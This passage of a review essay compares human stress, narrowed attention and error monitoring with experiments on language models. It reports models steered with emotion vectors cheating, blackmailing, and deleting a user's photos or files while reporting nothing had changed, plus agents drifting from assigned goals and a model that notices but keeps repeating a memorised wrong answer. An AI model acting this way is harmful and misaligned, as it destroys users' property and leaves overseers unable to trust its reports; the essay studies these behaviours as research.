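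The failure to name pain is also less striking if "pain" is the wrong name for what the injection produced. When Ferrara had Llama complete sentences beginning "I feel:", the pain direction led it to use words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but never a word for physical pain. Undisturbed readers took the Qwen models' altered answers for sadness more often than for pain, so a model that answered "sadness" might have been describing the state fairly well. But this doesn't explain why, in 78% to 100% of reports at the standard strength, the models answered that nothing had changed while the injection was still active.

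After a small amount of extra training on 80 tasks, the models correctly named the injected emotions on all 40 new tasks. But when Ferrara trained the two smaller models on only some states and tested them on others, the models mostly failed. Qwen labeled sadness as pain in every trial. The training had taught the models to label particular patterns, not to report their states in general. This is a reason not to treat a trained model's fluent report as evidence of broader self-knowledge.

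### Choices under an injected emotion

The pain direction also changed what the models did. In one test, a model had to choose between a button that would delete a user's photographs and one that would turn on a desk lamp. With the pain direction, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model deleted the photographs in 80% of trials, compared with 29% when Ferrara used the sadness direction. In related tests with the same model, some buttons were described as relieving its pain. After it pressed one that harmed the user, it never reported pain or any other change.

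Other controls show that experiments that add vectors need careful interpretation. When the 7-billion-parameter model could either relieve its pain by deleting the user's files or press a button that did nothing, adding the pain direction raised the share of deletions from 3.5% to 48%, but a random direction of the same size raised it to 35.6%. The larger model deleted the files in 67% of trials when the description of the harmful button came first and in 9% when it came second. Much of the effect may therefore be general disruption or a preference for the first option rather than a response to anything like pain. General disruption is a less convincing explanation for Claude's cheating, because the "calm" and "desperate" vectors changed the cheating rate in opposite directions.

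These models are far smaller than the Claude models in which Lindsey found some ability to detect injected concepts, so the result may not hold for the largest models. But it does show that a state can influence a model's choices, and be easy to read with a probe, even when the model's self-report is that nothing has changed. The cortisol results are partly similar. The students with high cortisol responses reported no more anxiety than the others, and the men who took hydrocortisone did not feel stressed. But nobody expects people to feel their hormone levels, and the students did report becoming more anxious.

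### Anxiety questionnaires and clinical interviews

The students filled in the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a standard questionnaire with separate parts for how anxious people feel at the moment and how anxious they generally are. Researchers have also given questionnaires like this to language models, sometimes after giving them distressing text to read. If a model's anxiety score rises after it reads about a car crash, its answers depend on the text. But the score need not describe a state of the model, because the model may only be answering as a person would after reading about a crash.

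Ferrara's controls suggest a better test, in which the experimenter also has the model fill in the questionnaire on behalf of someone unconnected to the crash, such as the writer of a neutral letter. If that score rises just as much, the distressing text has affected the model's judgments in general, and the rise in its own score is weak evidence about its own state. The experimenter could also compare the scores with the "afraid" and "calm" vectors. These should be read before the first question, because Martorell and Bianchi found that asking a model to rate its state changes the readings. A long questionnaire adds to the problem, because by the tenth item the model has nine of its own answers in the context and may simply stay consistent with them.

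Longer interviews don't avoid the problem. Anthropic had an outside psychiatrist talk to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for about 20 hours. The psychiatrist identified curiosity and anxiety as the model's main emotional states and predicted that it would work well despite hidden distress rooted in fear of failure. Anthropic calls the assessment exploratory and says it isn't evidence that the model has the same underlying processes as a person.

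The psychiatrist also wrote 475 prompts, most of them emotionally charged and meant to provoke defensive reactions such as denial or rationalization. Another Claude model scored the replies and found such reactions in 2% of Mythos Preview's answers and 15% of those from the older Claude Opus 4. The newer model may be less easily disturbed, or it may only have learned to write calmer answers. The second explanation is possible because the cheating experiments showed that composed text can accompany a strong "desperate" vector.

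### How far the comparison with human stress holds

In its work on emotion vectors, Anthropic uses "desperate" to name a measurable pattern that affects a model's behaviour, and says explicitly that this doesn't show whether the model feels anything. That claim is narrower than the one some readers objected to on social media, where, The Decoder reports, they said the work equated human experience with technical functions. On this reading, the comparison with people is useful for prediction. Repeated failure makes people desperate, and desperate people take shortcuts, so it made sense to look for the same sequence in a model, and the researchers found it.

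*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions whether the pattern functions like an emotion even in this limited sense. In people and other animals, an emotion reorganizes attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas the paper finds that Claude's vectors change its output without reorganizing these processes. It also points out that human emotions have variable signatures in the brain, while the patterns in Claude are consistent and separate. The tendency to continue a repetitive text could produce the 847 attempts with the broken tool, though they may look like a change in motivation. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a commentary from Stanford, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a model can teach us about those in brains.

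Human stress and a model's distress-like states also last for different reasons. Cortisol stays in the blood after a stressful speech is over, whatever the speaker does next. A language model has nothing comparable that persists once the text is gone. Its "desperate" vector returned to normal when it went back to writing ordinary emails after the blackmail. In a long run of failures, the vector can stay high because the failures are still in the context and the model is still adding to them. Removing them might therefore lower the vector at once.

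The largest gap is that the experiments on Claude and the smaller open models measured cheating, blackmail, harmful choices and reports of emotion, but not how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. In the cortisol studies, people did the task equally well, and the measured harm was to their confidence judgments. We can't infer from the model experiments that a "desperate" model loses metacognitive sensitivity, or that adding "calm" would restore it. A closer counterpart to the study of students would be to raise the "desperate" vector while a model answers two-choice questions, adjust the difficulty until its accuracy matches that of an undisturbed run, and compare the M-ratios. The experiment would also need a random vector that disrupts the model's output to the same degree, because disruption alone could make confidence less informative.

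## Narrowing of attention

In most of the experiments on load and stress, experimenters asked people to rate their answers. A driver who drifts out of her lane has to notice the mistake unprompted, and she may miss it if stress has narrowed her attention. Psychologists have studied this narrowing since the 1950s, but they have mostly measured what people see, remember and do, and less often whether people notice their own errors.

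### Fewer cues under arousal

Easterbrook (1959), in *The effect of emotion on cue utilization and the organization of behavior*, proposed that strong emotion reduces the range of cues that a person or an animal uses. Later writers usually state the hypothesis in terms of arousal, the activation of body and brain that runs from drowsiness to panic. According to Kahneman's *Attention and Effort* (1973), people at low arousal use irrelevant cues along with relevant ones. As arousal rises, they become more selective and stop using the irrelevant cues first, which improves their performance. If arousal keeps rising, they stop using relevant cues too, and their performance falls.

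Suppose a driver joining a motorway needs three cues: the gap in the traffic, the car in front and her own speed. Four others are irrelevant to the manoeuvre: the radio, a billboard, her passenger's chatter and a buzzing phone. Each rise in arousal removes one cue. A simple score for her driving multiplies the share of the relevant cues that she uses by the share of the cues she uses that are relevant:

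score = (r / 3) × r / (r + i)

Here r is the number of relevant cues in use, and i is the number of irrelevant ones. The last column of the table shows the same rule applied to an easier task, in which only one of the seven cues is relevant and she drops it last.

| Arousal | Relevant cues used | Irrelevant cues used | Score, three cues needed | Score, one cue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 3 | 4 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
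| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 7 (highest) | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Only the shapes of the curves are meaningful, not the exact scores. Performance rises and then falls when the task needs three cues, but keeps rising when it needs only one.

### The Yerkes–Dodson curve

Both shapes appear in an experiment on mice that the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson published in 1908. The mice had to tell two boxes apart to avoid an electric shock. When the choice was between black and white, they learned faster as the shock got stronger. When it was between black and grey, they learned fastest with a medium shock.

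Textbooks usually present the "Yerkes–Dodson law" as a single inverted U for every task. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* (Diamond, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) traces this version to psychologists of the 1950s, who asserted the curve without citing the 1908 mouse experiments. The difference matters here because Easterbrook's hypothesis explains both of the original results, whereas the single curve leaves out the result for the easy task.

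Random results can also seem to confirm the curve. *Easterbrook's Hypothesis and Eyewitness Cue Utilization* (Hill, 1983) quotes a calculation by the psychologist Michael Eysenck. An experiment can rank performance at low, medium and high arousal in six ways, and only the two rankings that put medium last contradict the curve. Random results would therefore seem to support it two thirds of the time.

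Diamond and colleagues concede that nobody can define task difficulty objectively, and they value Easterbrook's hypothesis partly because it replaces difficulty with a count of cues. But counting cues helps only if the researcher decides in advance which ones are relevant. Otherwise she can explain any improvement as the loss of irrelevant cues and any decline as the loss of relevant ones.

Kahneman accepts that high arousal narrows attention but doubts that narrowing explains the whole curve. If it did, a drowsy person's trouble would be taking in too much, which seems unlikely. People would also concentrate best when they are most aroused, but very agitated people are easily distracted. He resolves the second problem by comparing attention to a beam of light, which can be narrow and still jump about.

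### What people drop first

The best evidence for narrowing comes from experiments with a central and a peripheral task. Bahrick, Fitts and Rankin had people track a target while watching for occasional signals at the edge of their vision. When the experimenters raised the pay for both tasks, people tracked the target better but did worse on the signals. Bursill found a similar shift in people working in extreme heat and humidity. The shift disappeared when he emphasised the peripheral task, so people had been giving that task a lower priority, and the heat had not damaged their peripheral vision.

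People may prioritise what they attend to by how likely it is to appear. Hockey found that loud noise made people neglect targets at the edge, and he attributed this to the low probability of finding one there. Kahneman argues more generally that noticing rare events during a main task takes spare capacity, and that people have less of it when they are aroused.

The driver in the example always discards irrelevant cues first, but real people sometimes discard relevant ones instead. Broadbent briefly showed people red and white digits. Loud noise slightly helped those who reported as many digits of either colour as they could, but it hurt those who had to report only one colour. High arousal seems to make people more selective but worse at fine distinctions between what to keep and what to drop.

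### Signs of one's own error

Suppose the driver left her indicator on after the last turn, and its clicking replaces the radio as one of the four irrelevant cues. She could learn of her mistake from the clicking, but she doesn't need to hear it to join the motorway. By the fifth level of arousal she no longer hears it, so she gets a perfect score for the manoeuvre without knowing that she is misleading the drivers behind her.

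The experiments support the first half of this argument. Aroused people often concentrate on a central task at the expense of a peripheral one, and they especially neglect unlikely events. The second half is an inference, which assumes that people treat signs of their own errors like dim lights at the edge of a screen. Hockey's result gives some reason to think so, since a practised driver makes few mistakes and so has little reason to expect one. But the people in his experiment had to detect targets, not catch their own errors.

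There are also reasons to expect the opposite. *Acute psychological stress does not influence joint position reproduction performance*, a study of movement under stress, describes a model in which anxiety draws attention to threats instead of to the task. A person who is afraid of failing may treat a mistake as the main threat, so on this model a nervous pianist might hear every wrong note and lose her place in the music. *Conditions under which Arousal Does and Does Not Elevate Height Estimates* raises the possibility that arousal focuses people on their bodily signals, the scene in front of them, or both. If arousal does turn attention inward, a feeling of doubt might stand out more, or a pounding heart might make it harder to notice.

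At low arousal, the cue count's prediction about self-monitoring is doubtful. The drowsy driver in the table uses all seven cues, so the count predicts that she will hear the indicator. Kahneman argues that tired people may not evaluate their own performance at all, and so never make the extra effort that would wake them up. This would explain why sleep-deprived people do much better when someone tells them their results.

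He also reports that, in a long task that required people to detect occasional signals, noise led them to give fewer ratings of middling confidence. They tended to be either very sure or very unsure. They may have changed their criteria for each rating, or they may have used fewer cues and so had less conflicting evidence to weigh. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, or to show that people had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

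### When attention moves involuntarily

People can notice a loss of attention. In *Metacognition tracks sensitivity following involuntary shifts of visual attention*, Recht, Mamassian and de Gardelle (2022) showed people a faint striped patch on one side of a screen and asked which way it tilted. Shortly before the patch appeared, a black line appeared for 60 milliseconds on the same side or the opposite one. The line drew people's attention even though it did not predict where the patch would appear. After each answer, people said whether they were more or less confident than usual.

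When the line came 100 milliseconds before the patch, people were more accurate and more confident if the two were on the same side. The M-ratio didn't change measurably. The data were about four and a half times as likely if the line's position had no effect on the ratio as if it did. Only ten people took part, but each completed 1,680 trials, and in a larger online experiment, confidence also rose with performance. But Recht and colleagues cite several other experiments in which shifts of attention changed accuracy and confidence differently.

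This is evidence against the idea that people are automatically unaware of what they did not attend to. It is weaker evidence about stress, because a black line shifts attention for a fraction of a second and doesn't frighten anyone. People also had to rate their confidence after every answer, as in the dual-task experiments, whereas nothing prompts the driver to think about her indicator.

### Weapon focus

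Someone who sees a robber with a gun may remember the gun and little else, an effect that psychologists call weapon focus. *Of guns and geese* (Fawcett, Russell and colleagues, 2013) combined the research and found that a weapon lowered memory for the rest of the scene by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, about 70% of witnesses who saw no weapon remember more than the average witness who saw one. The effect was similar in laboratories, simulations and real crimes.

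How much a weapon impairs a witness's memory also depends on what the witness has to remember. *Meta-Analytic Review of the Weapon Focus Effect* (Steblay, 1992) combined 19 tests with 2,082 people in total. The effect size was 0.55 for remembering the culprit's features accurately, but only 0.13 for identifying the culprit in a line-up.

Weapon focus fits Easterbrook's hypothesis, but a gun is surprising as well as frightening. In one experiment, people remembered less about a business meeting when one of the men produced a gun, and also when he produced a stick of celery. A raw chicken in a hair salon had the same effect. A gun impaired memory at a sporting event but not at a shooting range, and when a priest held it but not when a police officer did. Since celery and raw chicken aren't frightening, people may simply look longer at whatever they didn't expect, in which case arousal isn't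 necessary for the effect. But Fawcett and colleagues found that the degree of threat also affected the size of the effect, so surprise may not be the whole explanation. *Myths of trauma memory* suggests another possibility, that a horrifying sight both holds attention and causes the emotion, so the emotion would accompany the narrowing without producing it.

Carlson, Pleasant and colleagues (2016), in *The Weapon Focus Effect*, also asked witnesses how sure they were. They analysed answers from 850 students, who had each watched a video of a man pointing a gun at the viewer, handing over a stapler, striking out with the stapler or handing over a stuffed toy. The students then looked for him in a line-up. When he was present, 63% to 68% identified him, whatever he had been holding. When he was absent, 26% of those who had seen the gun picked the innocent suspect, compared with 11% to 17%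 of the others. In these figures, only the difference between the gun and the toy was clearly significant.

In every condition, students who chose someone with high confidence tended to be right. Students who saw the gun seem to have taken in less about the man's face but noticed that they had, since their extra mistakes must have come mostly with lower confidence. This agrees with Recht and colleagues' findings and is the most direct evidence here about narrowing and self-monitoring. But the students watched a video in a place of their choice, so they were probably not very frightened, and the experimenters again asked them to rate their confidence.

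Researchers still disagree about whether weapon focus is reliable enough for use in court. EBSCO's reference article describes a study that tried to find what strengthens the effect but failed to reproduce it. Some participants in that study identified armed culprits more accurately than unarmed ones. In *Looking down the barrel of a gun*, Fawcett, Peace and Greve (2016) consider the effect robust enough to guide practice, as long as investigators account for what the witness expected to see.

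### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet approaching Miami noticed that the light confirming the nose wheel was down had not come on. They broke off the landing, levelled out at 2,000 feet, switched on the autopilot and began to investigate. While they worked, someone probably nudged the control column, which released the autopilot's hold on the altitude. The plane sank slowly towards the Everglades. A chime sounded when it had dropped 250 feet, but nobody mentioned it. The first officer did not remark until the last seconds that something had happened to the altitude. The crash killed 101 of the 176 people on board.

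The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the crew failed to monitor their instruments during the last four minutes because the light preoccupied them. The case closely matches the inferred part of the argument, because the altimeter showed the result of the crew's own mistake and was peripheral to the problem they were trying to solve.

The crash is much weaker as evidence that arousal narrows attention. The pilots thought they had a faulty bulb, and they had no reason to be afraid until it was too late. They also believed the autopilot was holding their height, so checking the altimeter would have seemed pointless. The altitude warning chimed at the flight engineer's station, but he had climbed below the cockpit to look at the wheel. Mental load, trust in the autopilot and the position of the loudspeaker could together account for the accident. The crash does show that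 a crew can lose track of its own errors without panicking, and it is one of the standard arguments for cockpit checklists.

### Strong motives, pleasant or unpleasant

Arousal may not be what narrows attention, if a calm crew can fixate on a bulb. Psychologists Philip Gable and Eddie Harmon-Jones argue that attention narrows as motivational intensity, the strength of the urge to approach or avoid something, increases, whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant.

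Researchers measured the breadth of attention with figures such as a large letter made up of small letters. People see the large letter more readily when their attention is broad, and the small ones when it is narrow. Pictures of desserts, which people want, narrowed attention compared with neutral pictures, especially when people expected to eat the desserts afterwards. A film about cats, which people like but don't crave, did not have this effect. Likewise, unpleasant pictures narrowed attention when they gave people a strong urge to act, and broadened it when they gave them little urge to act.

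Gable and Harmon-Jones also tried to separate motivation from arousal by having some people pedal an exercise bike. Pedalling did not change the breadth of attention, but the pictures still did. Similarly, in 1983 Hill put 40 male students on exercise bikes at different heart rates and showed them slides of a wallet theft. Heart rate had no significant effect on how well they remembered central or peripheral details. But his experiment could easily have missed an effect, because each group had only ten men and the peripheral questions may just have been harder.

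In *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?*, Sørensen and Barratt (2014) discuss an experiment in which pleasant and unpleasant pictures both widened people's pupils, a sign of arousal, but only the unpleasant ones made attention more selective. Gable and Harmon-Jones could explain this if the pleasant pictures gave people little urge to act. Sørensen and Barratt prefer to treat arousal and threat as separate causes. When they raised arousal in their laboratory without emotional pictures, by changing what people expected about the timing of a display, people separated targets from distractors better. They also point out that Easterbrook wrote of a drive to withdraw, which is closer to motivational intensity than the usual summary of his hypothesis suggests.

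The dispute matters for self-monitoring because the two explanations differ on who is likely to miss their own errors. If negative emotion narrows attention, frightened people should miss them. If strong motivation narrows attention, so should a researcher who is thrilled to be one step from the result she wants. A questionnaire about anxiety would not identify her as at risk, because she would report no distress.

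### Attention in a language model

"Attention" is also the name of a component in the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, but there the word means something different. For each token that it processes, an attention head gives a score to every token up to that point and converts the scores into weights:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and the weights add up to 1. The head then mixes information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. A large model has many heads in every layer, each with its own weights, so it has no single focus of attention that could narrow. A small weight is also poor evidence that a token has little effect on the output, because the same information may reach the output through another head or an earlier layer.

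An instruction can lose influence even as a model's attention weights spread out. If all the attention scores were equal, an instruction of 20 tokens would receive 2% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.02% in a text of 100,000. In real models the scores are far from equal, and a head can learn to favour an instruction wherever it appears, but an instruction could still lose influence because the weights had become broader. A better way to compare models with people is to test whether fewer of the available cues affect the model's behaviour under pressure.

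### "Panic" in a game of Pokémon

Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models (2025) describes something that looks like narrowing. An independent developer had Gemini 2.5 Pro play a Pokémon game on a live stream, with a tool for finding routes through the game's maps. When its Pokémon were in poor condition, the model kept writing in its reasoning that it needed to heal them or escape. During some of these stretches it stopped using the route-finding tool, and its reasoning became noticeably worse. This happened often enough for viewers to recognise it.

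The researchers describe the model as simulating "panic", in their own quotation marks, and don't claim that the model felt anything. The lapse resembles the last rows of the table more than the first, because the tool was highly relevant to escaping. It also differs from the 847-attempt run, in which Claude Mythos Preview kept using a broken tool.

The episodes are suggestive evidence at best. The report doesn't compare how often the model used the tool when its team was healthy and when it was not, so readers can't tell how large the change was. The tendency to continue repetitive text could also explain the lapse, since pages of reasoning about healing could make the model less likely to use the tool without anything resembling arousal. Ordinary forgetting is a less convincing explanation, because the researchers link the lapse to the periods when the condition lasted.

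### Instructions and goals that lose influence

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured how well models keep to a goal over a long task. They gave agents a goal in their standing instructions, then exposed them to competing objectives in simulated stock trading. All the models drifted from the goal to some extent. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept to it almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, even in the hardest setting. As the context got longer, the models became more likely to follow patterns in it, and this tendency correlated with drift.

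*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models on the same trading task. These mostly kept their goal, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they had to continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted as well.

Neither result looks much like Easterbrook's hypothesis. An agent that picks up another agent's drift is responding to too much of its context, which is closer to the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed. The agent departs from its goal because of a competing influence, not a shortage of cues. The experiments also don't show whether the agents knew they were drifting or still believed they were following their instructions, which are different problems.

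### Telling narrowing from forgetting

In people, a memory test after the event can't distinguish narrowing from forgetting. A witness who can't describe the robber's jacket may never have looked at it, or may have seen it and forgotten it later. To tell which happened, researchers have to measure attention during the event. In an early experiment on weapon focus, eye tracking showed that people looked more at the object in a man's hand, and less at his face, when the object was a gun rather than a cheque, which supports narrowing.

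The text given to a language model usually stays in its context, so an experimenter can check at any time whether the model still has access to it. Suppose an agent's main task is to repair a program, and its side duties are to log every change, leave one folder alone and report any mistake in its earlier work. The experimenter varies the length of the record separately from the pressure, which could come from a deadline or an added "desperate" vector.

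If the agent forgets its duties, it should start to neglect them as the record grows, with or without a deadline, and have trouble stating them when asked. If its attention narrows, it should neglect them under the deadline even when the record is short, starting with those that matter least to the repair. The repair should hold steady or improve, as tracking did when Bahrick and his colleagues raised the pay, whereas a general decline over long contexts would make the repair worse too. The agent should still be able to state its duties, and it should resume them without a reminder once the deadline is gone.

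Even this pattern would be ambiguous, because an agent that can recite a duty but doesn't perform it may have decided that the repair was more important. Its written reasoning might show this decision, but if it didn't, the agent could still have made it, since written reasoning doesn't always show what drives a model's behaviour.

To test self-monitoring in particular, the experimenter could plant some mistakes in the repair and others in the log. An agent whose attention has narrowed to the repair should catch the mistakes there but miss the ones in the log until someone tells it to check the log. If it still misses a mistake while looking at the line that contains it, narrowed attention does not explain the failure.

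## Errors that are noticed but not corrected

An agent can also recognise a mistake and still fail to fix it. In Nelson and Narens's terms, its monitoring works but its control doesn't. If the cause of the error remains, the agent keeps making the same error and noticing it, so the error signal recurs without effect, whereas an unnoticed error produces no signal.

The finished work can look the same in both cases. Suppose two writers each make 50 typing errors in a draft and then check it. One of them notices 10 errors and corrects all 10. The other notices 40 but corrects only 10. Both final texts contain 40 errors. If correction always follows noticing, the chance that an error gets corrected is

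P(corrected) = P(noticed) × P(corrected | noticed)

which is 0.2 × 1 for the first writer and 0.8 × 0.25 for the second. Better eyesight or a slower reading would help the first writer but would do little for the second. A confidence test wouldn't reveal the second writer's problem either, because she can tell her right words from her wrong ones quite well.

In the 1960s, the neuropsychologist Brenda Milner had patients sort cards by a rule, such as colour, which she changed without warning. In an extreme form of this failure, some patients with damage to the frontal lobes kept using the old rule even while they said that their choices were wrong. This may not show that they noticed the errors themselves, because the examiner tells patients after each card whether they were right, and they may only have been repeating what she said.

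### Conflict between two responses

To correct errors, a brain needs a way to detect trouble before it knows the right answer. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues proposed in *Conflict monitoring and cognitive control* (2001) that the brain registers conflict, the degree to which incompatible responses are active at the same time. Their standard example is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word appears in. The word "RED" in green ink activates the response "red" through reading and "green" through colour naming.

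In their network model, each response has a unit with an activation a, and incompatible units inhibit each other through a connection with a negative weight w. The conflict between two of them is −w × a₁ × a₂. With a weight of −1, this is just the product of the activations:

conflict = a₁ × a₂

If both responses have an activation of 0.5, the conflict between them is 0.25. If one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, the conflict is 0.09. The activations add up to 1 in both cases, so the difference comes only from how evenly the responses are matched. If both responses are weak, at 0.1, the conflict is only 0.01, so someone with no idea of the answer may be very unsure while having little conflict between responses.

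The product of the two activations also doesn't show which response is correct. If a strong habit activates the wrong response at 0.9 and the correct one is at 0.1, the conflict is still only 0.09, so the person may make the error before anything signals a problem.

In the second half of the model, which covers control, high conflict on one trial increases attention to the relevant information on the next. Botvinick and colleagues used this to explain a result from the flanker task, in which people respond to the middle letter in a row such as SSHSS. The outer letters interfere less when the previous row also contained conflicting letters. Mayr, Awh and Laurey (2003) challenged this explanation because the effect disappeared in their experiments when they left out trials that repeated the previous display. Whether or not people adjust in this way, the model shows where correction could fail.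 If conflict no longer changed attention, the monitor would keep registering it, but performance would stay the same.

### The brain's response to an error

When someone presses the wrong key in a fast task, electrodes over the front and middle of the scalp pick up a negative voltage within about a tenth of a second. Psychologists call this the error-related negativity. It comes too early for the person to have received any feedback.

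*The neural basis of error detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) attributes the brain voltage that follows an error to conflict between responses just after the key press. For example, the wrong response might have an activation of 0.9 and the right one 0.1 when a person presses the key. As the person continues to process the display, the right response strengthens and the wrong one fades. When both reach 0.6, the product of their activations, which measures conflict, has risen from 0.09 to 0.36. After a correct key press, further processing only strengthens the response already given, so conflict doesn't rise this way. On this account, the brain can detect errors without a separate component that represents the correct answer. Holroyd and Coles (2002) instead proposed that the voltage reflects a learning signal that events are going worse than expected.

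The brain can register an error that the person doesn't notice. Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001) asked people to look away from a cue that appeared at one side of a screen. Their eyes sometimes jumped to the cue before quickly moving to the correct side, and they often didn't notice. The error-related negativity was about as large for these unnoticed errors as for noticed ones. A later positive wave was much larger when people noticed the error, and they responded more slowly on the next trial only after errors they had noticed. Other laboratories have sometimes found a smaller error-related negativity for unnoticed errors, so the difference between the two signals may be less clear than this experiment suggests.

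In this task, people corrected errors they weren't aware of, which is the reverse of noticing an error and failing to correct it. A researcher who records only the early brain response therefore can't tell whether the person could report the error or would correct it.

Slowing down after an error isn't good evidence of correction, because it may reflect surprise rather than greater care. When Notebaert and colleagues (2009) made a task so hard that correct answers were rare, people slowed down after the correct ones.

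Research on obsessive-compulsive disorder fits the idea of a repeating signal more closely. Gehring, Himle and Nisenson (2000) found a larger error-related negativity in people with the disorder than in others. This agreed with the psychiatrist Roger Pitman's earlier proposal that people with the disorder have an error signal that nothing they do can switch off. A man who checks the stove, sees that it is off and still feels that something is wrong will probably check it again. But Hajcak, Franklin and colleagues (2008) found that the error-related negativity stayed large in children with the disorder even after treatment had reduced their symptoms. The man with the stove also differs from the second writer because his signal is a false alarm, whereas she leaves real errors in place.

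### Ironic process theory

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994) that monitoring can also cause the error it is meant to catch. His theory concerns people who try to keep a thought, such as a white bear, out of their minds. An operating process looks for something else to think about, which takes effort. A monitoring process, which takes little effort, searches for the unwanted thought so that the operating process can start again if the thought returns. But to search for a white bear, the mind has to keep some representation of one, and that makes the thought easier to trigger.

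Normally the operating process is strong enough to keep the unwanted thought out of mind. Load weakens this process because it depends on effort, but barely affects the search for the thought. The theory therefore predicts that under load, people who try not to think of something will think of it more than if they had not tried. This is the reverse of the capacity argument about load and confidence, in which monitoring takes more effort and suffers first. Both arguments can be right because rating one's confidence and watching for a single thought are different kinds of monitoring.

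The 1987 white bear experiment added no mental load, so it did not test this prediction. Wegner and his colleagues asked people to say aloud whatever came to mind for five minutes and to ring a bell whenever they thought of a white bear. People told to avoid the thought still had it repeatedly. When they were later free to think about it, they did so more than people who had been free to from the start. This later increase is called the rebound effect.

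Wegner and Erber (1992) tested the effect of mental load in *The hyperaccessibility of suppressed thoughts*. They gave people a target word, such as "house", and asked some to concentrate on it and others not to think about it. Everyone then responded to prompts such as "home" with the first word that came to mind. Under time pressure, those avoiding the target said it more often than those concentrating on it. In *The putt and the pendulum* (1998), Wegner, Ansfield and Pilloff extended the theory to movement. When people tried not to hit a golf ball past the hole, they overshot more if they also had to remember a six-digit number.

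The first meta-analysis (Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, 2001) gave the theory only partial support. It found a rebound after people stopped suppressing a thought but no general increase while they were suppressing it. Most of the experiments had not added any load, however, so they did not fairly test the main prediction. *Ironic effects of thought suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) covers 31 studies and separates experiments with load from those without. It found an increase during suppression only under load, as Wegner had predicted, and a rebound with or without it.

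This evidence reasonably supports the pattern of behaviour, but it doesn't show that a separate search causes it. Load might instead make people forget to look for distractions. The effect also doesn't always occur. Mamat and Anderson (2023) trained 120 adults for three days to block thoughts, and those who practised on their fears later found them less vivid. The training did not make the fears come back more often.

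### Asking a model not to think about aquariums

Lindsey ran an experiment on Claude models that looks much like Wegner's. He asked them to write a given sentence and, while writing it, to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second version of the prompt, he asked them not to think about it. He then compared the activations h for each token of the sentence with the concept vector v for aquariums, using cosine similarity:

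cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

This is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For a baseline, he made the same comparison with vectors for unrelated words.

All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. But in most models, the representation stayed above the baseline even when they were told not to think about the word. It tended to spike on particular tokens, with no obvious pattern. The difference between the two conditions emerged in the second half of the network and shrank towards the end. In the Claude 3 models, the representation was still above the baseline in the final layer, so it could have affected what they wrote, but in Claude Opus 4.1 it had faded by then.

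Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. The difference became much smaller or disappeared when Lindsey made the reward depend on whether the user thought about aquariums, or used a casual remark such as "I don't often think about aquariums". The models were therefore responding to what they were asked to do, and not only to whether the wording was positive or negative.

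The leftover representation resembles the white bear, but the result differs from Wegner's main one. Under time pressure, people said "house" more when avoiding it than when concentrating on it, whereas the models always represented the word less when prompted not to think about it. Lindsey also didn't vary load, whose role distinguishes Wegner's theory from a general claim that avoiding a thought is hard.

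A simpler explanation for the leftover trace doesn't involve any search for the forbidden thought. Unlike the baseline words, "aquariums" appears in the prompt, which the model can draw on at every token it writes. That alone might keep the word above the baseline. To find an ironic effect, a researcher would have to show that "don't think about aquariums" leaves a stronger trace than a neutral mention of aquariums, and that the trace grows with load. Lindsey suspects that the models use much the same mechanisms here as when they talk about a concept, and he notes that they may not need introspective awareness to do so.

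### Answer thrashing in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a much clearer case of noticing without correcting. During training, the model sometimes went back and forth between two answers to a problem while its reasoning became increasingly agitated. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and had also seen it in Claude Opus 4.5.

In the published example, the model is finding the area of a triangle. It reaches −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but writes 48. It checks the multiplication, gets 24, and then states a final answer of 48 cm². It writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and does it again. It then switches to capital letters, apologises, states that the answer is 24, writes 48 again, and writes that a demon may have possessed it. It also writes that it will accept 48 and move on, then takes this back. The working in its submitted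 solution correctly leads to 24, but the answer in the box is 48.

The model identified the wrong number almost every time and could give the correct one, but it was worse at explaining the cause. It referred to possessed fingers and a demon, which can't be the cause of a language model's errors, although these references may have been jokes. Lederman and Mahowald found the same division between noticing and explaining with injected concepts.

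Lindsey describes two ways a model could recognise that it didn't mean to write a word. It could work out again what it would have said, or it could consult a representation of its earlier intention. His experiment with planted words suggested that Claude Opus 4.1 did the second. In the triangle problem, the model had an easier method that didn't require introspection, because the correct working was already in its text and anyone could see that 48 didn't follow from it.

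### The first explanation

Anthropic often saw answer thrashing on problems for which the training data contained a wrong answer. In the triangle problem, 48 was labelled as correct, so training had rewarded the model for saying 48 even though its reasoning led to 24. The model seemed to have memorised 48 but could still calculate 24.

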